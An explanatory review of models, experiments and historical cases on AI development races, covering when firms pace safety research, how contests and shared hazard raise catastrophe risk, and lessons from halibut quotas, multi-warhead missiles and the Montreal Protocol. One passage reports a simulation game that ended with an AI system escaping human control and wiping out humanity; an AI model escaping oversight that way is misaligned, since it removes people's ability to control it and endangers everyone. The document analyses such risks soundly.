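Few companies would stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while safety research can handle the leading technology, but once the technology gets ahead, existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety research can keep up.

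As an illustration, let safety research move at half the firms' top speed and let firms discount the future at 10% a year. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 3%. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms have gone beyond the safety limit. The model then has three regions:

- If the yearly risk is below 1.5%, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. When both race, their profits grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster than when both pace, which outweighs the risk.
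- If the risk is between 1.5% and 3%, both would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slowed down while its rival raced would give up growth of 3% a year and get only a temporary reduction in risk.
- If the risk is above 3%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Pacing remains one.

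The boundaries fall as safety research speeds up, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. In the middle region, firms can sustain an agreement to pace by threatening to race forever after any breach. In the lowest region such a threat doesn't help, because the firms prefer racing to pacing. Yet even a 1.4% yearly risk makes disaster almost certain if they race for centuries. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

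The option to slow down can also expire. Suppose the risk is 2% a year and two evenly matched firms have already gone beyond the safety limit. If they pause, they still face that risk, without any growth, until safety research catches up. The formulas imply that they will pause only if this would take less than about 1.8 years. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, even though both would have chosen pacing at the start. A race can therefore become locked in without anyone making an irreversible decision, because each year of racing lengthens the pause that would be needed.

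Hidden progress makes pacing more fragile. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that there is a delay between developing new capabilities and deploying them, and that the capabilities bring profit, create danger and become visible to a rival only once they are deployed. A firm could then race in secret and build up a lead that its rival cannot immediately erase. In the example, pacing fails however short the delay is if the yearly risk is below 1.5%. At 1.6%, it survives only if the delay is less than about ten months. At 2%, it survives a delay of up to 4.6 years, and above 3% it can survive any delay.

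In this model a shorter delay can only help, unlike in the model with permanent stopping and low trust. Each firm knows that the other is rational, and a firm that discovers the other has cheated can start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

### Which assumptions lead to which result?

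The threat of a large disaster does not restrain a race when each party is sure its rival will go ahead regardless. It can when one party's restraint makes the other's more likely, or reduces the risk by itself. The prize also matters. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), neither competition for the prize nor the shared hazard alone explains how fast AI companies race.

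| Model | What happens if one party holds back | Effect of a larger disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway | No effect on when the parties deploy, or earlier deployment if each thinks itself the safer |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may hold back too, but one racer is enough to cause the full risk | Mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does mutual racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | The cautious state may still win, and would then win safely | Mutual restraint becomes stable, and eventually the best choice whatever the rival does |
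| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | A willing rival follows once it learns of the stop | Firms stop sooner and need less trust, unless the danger persists after they stop |
| Fudenberg and Koh, reversible pausing | The rival catches up and may then slow down as well | Pacing becomes possible, and at high risk endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

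## What makes a race faster and more dangerous?

Fudenberg and Koh treat safety research as advancing at its own rate, however hard the firms race. In other models, a racer gains speed by taking fewer precautions. How much safety it gives up depends on how many rivals it has, what winning is worth, how near the finish is, and what the racers know about one another.

Later models of this kind build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

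A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a team to close by being reckless.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it by reducing its own safety to just under 0.7, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could not win even by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, because the follower would gain less by overtaking.

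### Is it safer for rivals to know less?

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's skill, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum skill (*µ*) | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
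| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In the first row, such a team has a 50% chance of winning if both teams are completely safe. Cutting its safety by 0.1 would raise that to 55%, but a tenth of its victories would then end in disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49.5%. The team therefore has no reason to take the risk, but it would have one if it learned that it was weak, or that it was strong but had a rival close behind.

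The other two situations are harder to compare. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's skill is public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close in skill. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, as in the first row, but safer in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, although in their summary they say more simply that information increases the danger.

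They also assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one in which a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

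More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners achieves little when luck settles the outcome. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the model's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge makes states compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, and harder if it reveals a narrow one. The reduction is stronger when luck matters, and the increase is stronger when a small lead is enough to win.

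Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the range was far narrower. If they are right, revealing each side's progress could calm a race in its early years and intensify it near the end. They do not measure decisiveness in any real race, though, so it is hard to say when the effect would reverse.

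Risk is even higher if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for instance through dangerous tests during development. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because they partly protect its rival's victory instead of its own. If the two sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, the formula implies that safety falls by 45%, unless safety would otherwise be at its maximum.

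In all these games, each side chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can watch each other and respond, and found that openness helps them keep to a safe pace. Knowing who is ahead can therefore encourage recklessness, even where knowing who is keeping an agreement makes restraint easier.

### Why a near finish and a distant one call for different rules

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds. Teams earn income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Teams that cut corners move faster, but they risk a setback that costs them everything they have earned. A regulator may also catch them, in which case they earn nothing that round. Over time, teams copy whichever behaviour has earned the most.

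When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of a setback. If the prize is worth 100 per round to a careful team that wins it alone, the payoffs per round are roughly:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **A cuts corners** | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 |

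In the race Han and colleagues study, both teams earn more when both cut corners if the risk is below 33%. If it is above 78%, careful behaviour spreads without any rules. Enforcing safety at these levels might have no effect or even do harm. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce it in the range in between, which they call the dilemma zone. From 33% to 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, a team facing a careful rival would rather be careful too, which makes the race an assurance game.

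When the finish is distant, the prize hardly matters and teams care about their regular income. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, the risk of a setback is 20%, and the regulator catches a reckless team half the time. The formulas then give:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 0.96 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.96, 1.8 | 1.2, 1.2 |

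Each team does better by being careful whatever the other does, partly because it gets the whole market whenever the regulator catches its rival cutting corners. Yet both would earn more if they both cut corners. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

That advice depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues define welfare as the teams' average payoff, and even when they let the harm from a setback spread, they spread it only among the racers. If a technology's failure could harm millions of bystanders, recklessness would be better for everyone in fewer cases, and perhaps in none. They also measure payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts for 50% more. The 33% threshold comes entirely from valuing speed this way.

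### How fast would AI companies go?

Gan's model of AI companies combines the contest, the shared danger and the time left, and quantifies each. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. More capable AI also speeds up research, so the second half of the progress happens in about the last three months.

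The hazard comes partly from using powerful systems and partly from training stronger ones. The two contribute equally at full speed, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the progress. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability.

Safety knowledge reduces the hazard at every later stage, and a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts that hazard by 64%. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

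Finally, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. If three labs arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. If one arrives a year before the other two, which arrive together, its chance rises to 55%.

Gan determines how fast the labs go by asking how much safer an extra month must make the takeoff for them to accept the delay. If a common rule binds all the labs, one of them still gets the prize, so they lose only 0.25% of the value at stake by waiting a month, which is their monthly discount rate. They should therefore slow down as long as another month reduces total hazard by more than 0.0025.

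A lab deciding alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three labs, but the lab counts only its own. The safety benefit must therefore be three times the lab's loss to persuade it, or 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% per month.

The next table shows the results for each combination of these forces. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share in the same row.

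| What drives the labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the hazard each lab ignores | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

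The slow takeoff in the last row depends heavily on the growth of computing power. Labs can finish with 0.06% of their computing power only because it doubles every six months, which gives them about 2,900 times their starting amount after 69 months. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would help much less. The best such rule leads to a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

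Using more computing power for safety helps too, but racing labs respond by going faster. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, they would put the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share used for safety, a common rule on capability research would lower it to 4.1%.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

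Racing raises the probability of catastrophe to 75%, about 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. This gap comes from the contest between labs and the hazard they ignore, and the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the gap, or 91%, so the ignored hazard appears to account for only 9%. If the labs first start counting the full hazard, the probability falls to 33%, which closes 61% of the gap and leaves 39% for the contest. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

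The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm acts as if every private benefit of speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore eliminates most of the danger, so most of the reduction is attributed to whichever is removed first. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable convention, but the contest has no single correct share of the risk.

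In Gan's model, labs would escape both forces if they published every finding immediately. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety audits, leaves both forces in place.

The split also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If its probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the figure to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if second, and 44% on average.

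### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

The inputs in the first row of that table (18 months, 75% and three companies) come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example". It also supposes that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how quickly safety knowledge grows.

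Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Discounting and the ignored hazard explain a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5%. Anything else that makes real labs hurry would therefore show up in the model as a stronger contest.

Optimism about the risk may be one cause. The model's labs know that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and they race anyway because the prize is so attractive. Real executives may think the risk is lower. According to surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%, although those figures are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is below about 11.8%, the model's calibration fails, because discounting and the ignored hazard alone would push labs beyond the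 assumed 50%. Competition would therefore not be needed to explain the speed of a lab that believed the median survey answer.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so labs avoid more of it by hurrying, and no strength of contest makes them settle at 50%. They still race. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. The calibration also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, because labs then learn too little from safety research.

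The common rule probably also looks slower than it needs to be because each lab must choose one research share for the whole takeoff, although most of the danger comes near the end. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant limit on research adds most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low, when time is less valuable. A rule that tightened as AI improved might reduce risk by a similar amount with a shorter delay.

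The model also leaves out labs' revenue from customers during the takeoff and any harm a catastrophe does to people outside the industry. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for slowing down but would not change what a profit-seeking lab does.

### Which conclusions hold across the models?

More rivals usually make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes into speed and less into safety. In Gan's model, where each lab brings its own computing power, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. Those figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If it does, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs. Han and colleagues find that with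 more teams near the finish, there is no longer a range in which careful behaviour spreads without regulation.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which adding teams makes the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This happens only when skill matters so much that the race is fairly safe anyway.

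A bigger prize or a stronger dislike of losing increases the danger in every model that varies either. Cutting the prize in Gan's model from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In that model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off on deploying unless it catches up with the leader.

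Racers also tend to be more reckless when the finish is near. In Han and colleagues' model, the prize then outweighs the income teams earn on the way. In Gan's model, a short takeoff makes it more attractive to get through the dangerous stage quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the remaining steps become clearer.

The effect of extra resources is less predictable. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses once the market is large enough that firms race at a loss. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, explains that with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because developers spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore slow a small industry while making it more dangerous.

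## Do people and states race as the models predict?

The models so far assume that racers work out their best response to one another. Economists can test whether people do this by having volunteers, usually students, play the games for small sums of money. The experimenter can change one feature of a race and keep everything else the same. Real races have far larger stakes, but nobody can rerun one without the rival to see what difference the rival made.

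### Do rivals make people act too early?

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) gave 72 students a simple version of the investment problem. In each round, a student watched the value of an opportunity move up and down, rising on average, and could invest at any moment. Investing cost each student a different, private sum of between 50 and 80 points, and the opportunity could vanish without warning. Students played some rounds alone, while in others three students watched the same opportunity and only the first to invest got anything.

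A student with a cost of 60 and no rivals does best by waiting to invest until the value reaches about 90, or 108 in a second version in which opportunities tended to last longer. With two rivals, the student does best by investing at about 67 in both versions.

The students behaved much as this predicts. When alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 points in the first version and 87 in the second, but when they had rivals, the median was 66 or 67. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. In the published version of the study, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) conclude that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest.

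When alone, though, most students invested well before the best moment, so rivalry could destroy less option value than the theory implies. With rivals, they also invested earlier as they gained experience. Given how the other students actually behaved, the most profitable simple rule was to invest once the value was 7.5 points above cost. The students started close to this margin, but over 25 rounds their own margin shrank to about 4 points in one version and 3 in the other, so by the end they were investing earlier than was good for them individually.

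These conditions were unusually favourable to preemption because the losers got nothing, the groups changed every round, and players could not make agreements. The experiment therefore does not test Weeds's prediction that rivals will sometimes wait together, which depends on a second mover still having a chance to win.

### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added a choice about safety. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In each round, a player chose either a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and earned more straight away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

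A winner who had taken unsafe steps might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who had taken only unsafe steps, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which version the pair was playing. A player who had taken unsafe steps half the time faced half that risk. The table gives the results from the second round onwards, along with what self-interested players would do according to Domingos and Han's analysis of four simple strategies:

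| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Prediction for self-interested players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | Always unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | Always unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | Always safe, if the rival is too |

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would affect how often they chose unsafe steps. The data supported neither prediction.

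The results also fit the theory poorly, since it predicts a switch from one extreme to the other between 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han reproduced the pattern with a model in which successful strategies spread, but in the best fit, players were 200 times less sensitive to differences in earnings than in their reference version.

People took more unsafe steps when the maximum risk was only 10%, but the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other differences between players. Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and they recruited its players later. South Africans made up 69% of those players, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

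Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Such searches are more likely to turn up coincidences, so the results are best treated as hypotheses for another experiment. The strongest pattern was that players tended to match their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing an unsafe step after a rival's safe one, that chance would rise to about 70% after an unsafe one.

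Some of this may reflect the players' general recklessness rather than a response to the rival. If two reckless people are paired, each will often choose unsafe steps after the other has done so, even if neither is paying attention. When Domingos and Han allowed for each pair's general level of recklessness, the estimated effect after a player's own safe step fell by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

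The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe steps, falling behind was associated with more unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were more likely to take another.

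The most important difference from the models of shared disaster is that a setback in this experiment hurt only the player who suffered it. A player who lost the race faced no risk at all. The experiment shows that many people will gamble with their own winnings to get ahead of a rival, but not whether they would do so if the rival or a bystander could also lose everything.

The stakes were also tiny. People may take risks with £2 that they wouldn't take with a company, but they also feel little pressure to win £2. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a real laboratory would cut corners. A comparison between two situations within the experiment is more likely to hold outside it, because both had the same small stakes, but it still needs testing with higher stakes.

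Replacing the volunteers with language models does not solve this problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play similar races and found that they differed in how they responded to risk, opponents and their position in the race. Rewording the description of a situation without changing its meaning could also change how a model played later. The study presents these findings as exploratory.

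### Does fear of a shared disaster bring people together?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people respond to a shared danger. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each group member 5 cents, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up in debt.

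When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, they were in an assurance game. If each bought 15 chips, everyone received €32.50. A student who bought none while the others bought 15 each would have caused the disaster and received €22.75.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the students learned where it was only after they had paid. This uncertainty turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The students could still be certain of avoiding disaster by buying all 200 chips, which would leave each of them with €30. But if one student bought none while the other nine bought all they could, the group would still have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and that student would get €37 on average.

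The students discussed targets and made pledges before they paid, but neither was binding. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and in each of the other two, one person caused the failure by breaking a pledge. With an uncertain threshold, all 20 groups suffered the disaster. In the version described above, the groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

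Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the disaster would cost them between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

How well do people need to know where the threshold is? One extra €1 chip earns its buyer 5 cents, so it costs 95 cents on balance. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an extra chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. It is worth buying only if 15/*w* is more than 0.95, which means that *w* must be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of this line:

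| Where the threshold could be | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The collapse between the second and third rows occurs close to where the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

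A group that starts out uncertain might still recover if better information arrives in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. When groups knew they had to pay a total of $120 to avoid disaster, 90% did. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only 30% paid at least $120.

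Some of the uncertain groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. When the new range was $84 to $156, 40% of groups reached $120. When it was $108 to $132, 70% did, though with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 30% could be due to chance. The more precise warning clearly increased what people paid in the second half, but only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

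People were also more generous than self-interest predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues' theory predicts that self-interested groups facing the widest range will pay about $11 in total, but the actual groups paid $101 on average. People also cooperate outside university campuses. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers and found that those facing a threshold fished, on average, in a way that kept future opportunities open for the group.

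These experiments support the idea, central to RAND's model of the AGI race, that a large enough shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. They add the condition that the parties must know fairly precisely what would trigger the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms know how far safety research allows them to go. If real firms disagreed widely about that limit, each might reasonably hope that its next step would do no harm, and pacing would be harder to sustain than the model implies.

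However, nobody in the threshold experiments won a prize for being first. The students were tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. In a race, competitors also fear losing to a rival if they hold back, so cooperation could well be harder for them than it was for the students.

### What can a simulation game show?

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies trying to build very advanced AI. Each turn, the teams choose their actions in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

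No team in these games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments and then neglected it in private. When one side was about to win, the other often attacked, as Powell's account of sudden shifts in power would predict. Some games went better, often because the players had paused development well before the final stage.

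The game itself may have caused much of the racing, so these results may be weaker evidence that people race than they look. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, decided the results of the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly so that players would take that possibility seriously. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so many players probably already knew how a story about an AI race is supposed to go.

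TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The game ended with an AI system escaping human control and wiping out humanity. According to TIME, the rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. It also reports that the game's creators readily admit it is a flawed way to predict the future, and that their aim in Paris was to convey urgency.

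A game like this can reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out. For example, theft of AI models or trade secrets was one of the most common events, and it could wipe out a lead that a team had spent the whole game building. But 43 games with similar players and the same designers cannot show how likely these events are. A better test would have different teams write the rules, including some who doubt that AI is dangerous, and compare what the players do.

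### The halibut fishery that stopped racing

People tend to remember historical races that have a clear moral, so a few famous cases can't show how often races end badly. These cases are better evidence of whether competition caused a particular result, especially if the rules changed while most other things stayed the same, as in the Pacific halibut fishery.

The United States and Canada have long limited the total halibut catch through a joint commission, but for most of the twentieth century nobody divided that total among the boats. Each crew could keep whatever it caught before the fleet reached the limit, so crews bought faster boats and more gear. The season off Alaska had once lasted for months. By the early 1990s, it had shrunk to two or three openings of about a day each in the main fishing grounds.

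The overall catch limit gave the halibut stock some protection, so the main loss was the crews' option to choose when to fish. Crews had to go out even in a storm, since the next opening might be months away. They also landed so much fish at once that processors had to freeze most of it, although fresh halibut sold for more.

Canada gave each boat in British Columbia its own share of the catch in 1991, and the United States did the same for Alaska in 1995. A crew with a guaranteed share gained nothing by catching it before anyone else. British Columbia's season lengthened from six days in 1990 to more than 200 in 1991. Alaska's stayed at a few days until its rules changed, then lasted about eight months.

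The season had also shortened because high prices attracted more boats and because crews in the 1980s adopted a new type of hook that caught halibut much faster. But crews still used the hooks after the rules changed, and the two regions' fleets fished neighbouring waters under the same commission. Both seasons lengthened just as their quotas arrived, four years apart, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

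Halibut could still be an unusually favourable case. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched 39 US fisheries that adopted such quotas with similar ones that did not, and found strong evidence that the quotas lengthened seasons. This makes fishing the best-supported real example of a destructive race that ended when the reward for speed disappeared. But a catch is much easier to divide than the prize in many other races, because officials can weigh fish and exclude boats that have no quota.

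### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s, American engineers worked out how to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterwards.

Missiles that carry several warheads can make striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 100 missiles to destroy 50 of the other side's. With three warheads per missile, it could target all 100 silos with 67 missiles and have 33 left. Missiles on submarines still made a first strike extremely dangerous, but each side now had more reason to worry about its silos.

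Once the two countries had tested and deployed the weapons, they could no longer agree to a ban that each could verify from a distance. A military will not rely on a new missile without flight tests, and each side could observe the other's tests. After the tests were complete, satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile.

The two governments discussed a ban in 1970. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. That would have let it catch up, and the United States could not have checked whether it was keeping its promise. Their 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through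 the implications more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

The loss was partly reversed. A treaty signed in 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect. The United States later removed the extra warheads from its land-based missiles anyway, but Russia kept missiles with several warheads.

It is harder to show that competition caused this outcome than it was for halibut. American officials argued that they needed more warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which is a competitive motive. But the United States kept deploying the weapons after a 1972 treaty strictly limited those defences. The new missiles were also a cheap way to cover more targets, and they suited the armed services and the engineers who had solved the technical problem. The Soviet Union, whose missiles were large enough to carry many warheads, might have built them even if the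 United States had held back.

The same talks between the same two governments also produced a treaty limiting missile defences, which lasted for thirty years, so rivalry did not make restraint impossible. One plausible reason that missile defences were easier to limit is that they needed large radars that were easy to see, and neither side had yet built a large system. The missile case therefore supports a narrower claim than the models of an unstoppable race: an agreement is harder to reach once one side has a working weapon and the other can no longer easily check what that side is giving up.

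### Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Some of these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for a century, so every year of delay would have done damage that later governments could not quickly undo. Countries have now ended almost all production of the chemicals the treaty originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about the mid-2060s. Without the treaty, continued CFC production would have ruled out this recovery for generations.

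Phasing out CFCs looked like a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that kept making them would save money and still benefit from other countries' cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the Montreal Protocol changed the game by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country gains 10 by not joining but loses 15 if the other countries restrict its trade. It will want to join if it expects most of the others to, but if few do, the restrictions will do it little harm and it is better off staying out. This is an assurance game, and once enough large economies had signed, the rest had good reason to follow.

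This explanation fits the fact that every country eventually joined. But the parties hardly ever had to use the restrictions, which we would expect whether the threat worked or was unnecessary.

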